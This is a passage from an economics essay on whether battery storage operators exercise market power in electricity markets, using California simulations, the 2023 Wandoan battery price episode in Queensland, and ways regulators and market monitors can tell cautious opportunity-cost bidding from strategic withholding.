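| 25,000 | 31.02 | 33.87 | 58% |

As in the linear model, market power matters more as the fleet grows. Prices here are higher with the 25,000 MWh monopolist than with the 10,000 MWh one, which could not happen in the two-hour model. Over a full day with changing conditions, extra capacity gives the monopolist more schedules to choose from, and the most profitable one is not necessarily better for consumers.

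California has since passed all three fleet sizes. If its 15.07 GW of batteries in March 2026 could run for four hours, they would hold about 60,000 MWh. The reassuring results for small fleets therefore no longer describe the state as a whole, although the last row is not a forecast either, because many firms share the fleet.

Butters and colleagues also simulate two operators with 5,000 MWh of storage each. The operators take turns moving first, and in each five-minute interval the second responds to the first, so the game is not Cournot competition. As expected, the two operators trade more than a monopolist and less than competitive batteries. Yet the average evening price is higher with two operators ($46.71 per MWh) than with one ($46.09) or under competition ($45.04).

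A market with more competition can have a slightly higher average price because power stations are costly to start and speed up. Two operators normally sell more in the evening than a monopolist does, so fewer power stations are running. If a sudden shock then raises the price, both operators hold back, and the system has less generation ready to respond. The resulting price spikes are large enough to raise the average. Prices are therefore a poor substitute for a direct measure of welfare. Butters and colleagues do not report generation costs for the monopoly and duopoly cases, so their results do not give a price of anarchy.

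As in South Australia, consumers' savings are much larger than the welfare gain. The first 1,000 MWh of competitive batteries would have cut retailers' spending on electricity by $124 million a year, but generation cost by only about $14 million. The batteries' trading profit would have been $14.5 million, close to the social saving. With 50,000 MWh, the social saving would have been $351 million, well above the profit of $224 million.

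### The Queensland battery that asked for $10,000

Simulations derive bids from an assumed motive, but a regulator has to infer the motive from the bids, as an episode in Queensland in March 2023 illustrates.

Australian operators can change their offer prices shortly before trading, which is called rebidding. A plant offered at the price floor of −A$1,000 per MWh will run at almost any price, while one offered near the cap, then A$15,500 per MWh, will run only in an emergency.

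RenewEconomy's *The big battery being used to push electricity prices to the market cap* describes the regulator's findings about a 100 MW battery at Wandoan. On 16 March, operators withdrew about 600 MW of cheap coal capacity because of problems at the plants. Just before 6 pm, 325 MW of pumped hydro at Wivenhoe also became unavailable for technical reasons. The energy company AGL then moved 91 MW of the battery's capacity from the price floor to about A$10,000, and this offer set the market price. AGL said it did this because the battery's charge was low. It did something similar with the battery the next day.

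The battery accounted for only about 9% of the capacity that became unavailable or more expensive that evening. It could set the price because the rest of the market had so little spare capacity. The Australian Energy Regulator noted that demand in Queensland was also close to a record on 17 March, and attributed the quarter's high prices partly to heatwaves.

AGL may have made the rebid to get a high price for the energy it was selling elsewhere. Or the battery may have had so little energy left that selling it immediately would have left none for a worse shortage an hour later. Either reason could explain an offer of A$10,000, so we can't tell which is correct from the offer or the price it set.

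Batteries have since played a larger part in Australian price spikes. RenewEconomy's *Big batteries lead charge in high priced grid events* covers a March quarter in which the price cap was A$17,500 and 11 prices exceeded A$5,000. The regulator said two new batteries led the bidding in some of the most expensive events, while coal and gas plants struggled to keep up with changes in the five-minute market. A growing fleet of fast plants would be expected to set the price more often, whether or not their owners have market power.

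### Why a price-taking battery also asks a high price

An operator that sells 1 MWh from a battery now cannot sell it later. The opportunity cost of selling now is the most the operator could expect to earn from that energy at another time, which can be far higher than the price in a typical hour.

Suppose a battery holds 1 MWh and its operator has 12 more hours in which to sell it. In each hour there is a 1% chance that the price will be $10,000, and otherwise it will be zero, so the average price is $100. But the chance of at least one spike in the 12 hours is about 11%, so an operator who waits for one will earn about $1,140 on average. The operator should turn down an offer of $1,000 now, even though the battery is too small to affect any price.

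Waiting is also good for society if the price spike reflects a real shortage, because the system can use power from a station at $1,000 now and save the battery's energy for a time when buyers would pay $10,000. On about 89% of days no spike arrives, and an outsider sees only that the operator declined to sell at $1,000 and sold nothing.

Qin, Lestas and Xu (2024), in *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders*, develop this argument for batteries that cannot influence prices. If prices have no upper or lower limit, such a battery's offers can be arbitrarily high even when average expected prices are moderate, because it can sell when prices are very high and avoid selling when they are very low. A price cap limits the offers to a ceiling that depends on the prices the battery expects. Qin and colleagues also find that these high offers can lower the total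 cost of running the system at suitable levels of uncertainty, and they test this in simulations based on New England's system.

They conclude that storage participates honestly and does not manipulate the market. Their model cannot support that as a general claim, because it assumes that the battery has no market power. It does show that a high offer is not proof of manipulation.

The problem predates large batteries. Qin and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Harvey and Hogan argued that uncertainty could reduce the supply from plants with limited energy, such as pumped hydro, more than market power does. Harvey and Hogan also argued that the most realistic course might be to exempt these plants from rules against withholding. Such plants had a small share of the market then. An exemption would be riskier in a state where storage is one of the largest sources of power in the evening.

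Physical limits can also make a battery look idle when prices are high. Energy-Storage.news' *South Australia battery storage captures 4-hour AU$1,000/MWh price event* describes a heatwave in which prices stayed above A$1,000/MWh for four hours. The state's batteries could run at full power for just under 1.5 hours and began the event about 90% charged, so they could average only about a third of full power over the four hours, regardless of who owned them. They rationed their energy between 6pm and 9pm.

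Two South Australian batteries began another evening with only 13.5% and 4.5% of a full charge, and the price reached the A$20,300/MWh cap twice that evening, according to Energy-Storage.news' *South Australia hits AU$20,300/MWh price cap twice in one evening*. Batteries may also have to keep some energy in reserve to provide the frequency-stabilising services they have sold to the grid.

### How to tell caution from market power

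Buying behaviour may be the clearest way to distinguish caution from market power. In the formulas of Qin and colleagues, a price-taking operator that expects a price spike values stored energy more, so it raises both its selling price and the price it will pay. Suppose the operator values a stored MWh at $1,000, its battery loses 10% of the energy each time it charges or discharges, and the running cost is $10 per MWh sold. It will pay up to $900 per MWh to charge and ask about $1,120 to discharge. An operator with market power also asks for more when selling, but offers less when buying. An operator that sets high prices for both selling and buying is therefore more likely to be cautious than strategic. This test does not work when the battery is already full.

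A second test uses results over many days. If the battery is a cautious price-taker with accurate forecasts, holding energy back should pay for itself at market prices, with small losses on most days and large gains on a few. A strategic owner accepts an average loss on the last MWh it holds back because it profits from the higher price on everything else it sells. Price spikes are rare, so telling strategy from bad luck could take years of data.

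A regulator also needs to know the firm's total position, including its power stations, retail customers and contracts, to judge whether the firm gained from the price its battery set. If the firm raises its offer prices after buying another power station, while forecasts and the battery's charge are unchanged, caution probably isn't the reason.

The regulator also needs to know what the operator knew at the time: the battery's charge, the available price and demand forecasts, any reserve commitments, and how much the price would have moved if the battery had offered more. It cannot infer any of this from market prices and accepted quantities alone. If, for example, the operator gives low charge as the reason for a rebid, the regulator still needs to check why the charge was low and whether the operator could have bought more electricity earlier.

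California offers another possible test because battery operators there can submit prices for buying and selling in both the day-ahead and real-time markets. Anunrojwong and colleagues predict that large owners shift sales to the real-time market, and they report bids that fit this prediction. But a price-taker may do the same, since Butters and colleagues expect arbitrage to be most valuable in that market.

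Comparing average day-ahead and real-time prices for the same hour can help identify market power. A price-taker gains by selling day-ahead whenever that price is above the expected real-time price, because it can buy the energy back in real time instead of delivering it. A large owner may wait to sell in real time even when the price there is lower on average, as the monopolist did in the earlier two-market example. Persistent delay in such hours would point to market power, unless operators feared that a fault would force them to buy energy back during a price spike.

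*Large-scale battery storage, short-term market outcomes, and arbitrage* (Lamp and Samano, 2022) documents when California's batteries charge and discharge. According to Butters and colleagues, it finds that batteries respond to prices at certain hours of the day and that this has reduced the variation in wholesale prices. Both a planner and a monopolist would buy at midday and sell in the evening, so the timing of trades shows that batteries are doing arbitrage but not whether they are doing enough of it.

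### Why monitors struggle to set a reference bid

Market monitors often compare a plant's offer with a reference bid, which is an estimate of the plant's true cost. A monitor can estimate this cost for a gas plant by multiplying the price of gas by the amount the plant burns, but for a battery it has to estimate the opportunity cost, which depends on future prices.

According to Qin and colleagues, California's rules allow for this by including in the reference a predicted price that depends on how long the battery can discharge. A four-hour battery can sell at full power in its four best hours. If the five highest predicted prices are $200, $150, $120, $90 and $60, selling in any hour outside the top four means giving up the $90 sale, so the opportunity cost is $90.

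This method works well when the forecast is reliable, but a single predicted price for each hour leaves out the value of waiting for a rare spike. In the 12-hour example, the predicted price is always $100, while the stored energy is worth about $1,140. The battery would run out before most shortages arrived if a market monitor capped its offer price at $100. If the monitor allowed every owner to offer energy at $1,140, an owner with market power could withhold energy without breaking any rule.

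The reference bid also has to change with the battery's charge, because the last MWh in a nearly empty battery is worth more than one of many in a full battery. The price forecast itself depends on the owner's behaviour. If traders expect a large battery to withhold this evening, the predicted price will be higher, which raises the battery's reference bid and makes its withholding look justified.

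### Measured concentration

Butters and colleagues report a Herfindahl index of 1,347 for California's batteries in 2018, on the scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. That corresponds to 0.135 on the scale used in the earlier formulas, or about 7.4 equal firms. In the linear model with one market, that many equal firms would lose about 1.4% of storage value.

The actual loss from withholding in 2018 was probably even smaller, because the fleet was tiny. California's utilities had at least 126 MW of batteries by 2019, less than 1% of the capacity in place in March 2026. After so much growth, the fleet may have a very different set of owners, so the 2018 index is weak evidence about competition today. The index also covers the whole state, so it does not show how many firms compete behind a full transmission line.

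An index based only on batteries can mislead in the other direction. RenewEconomy calls Wandoan the only big battery fully operating in Queensland in early 2023, which would give the state's batteries the highest possible index. But Wandoan competed with the much larger pumped-hydro plant at Wivenhoe and with every power station that could run in the evening. It had little influence over the price on an ordinary day, and gained more on 16 March when several of those competitors dropped out.
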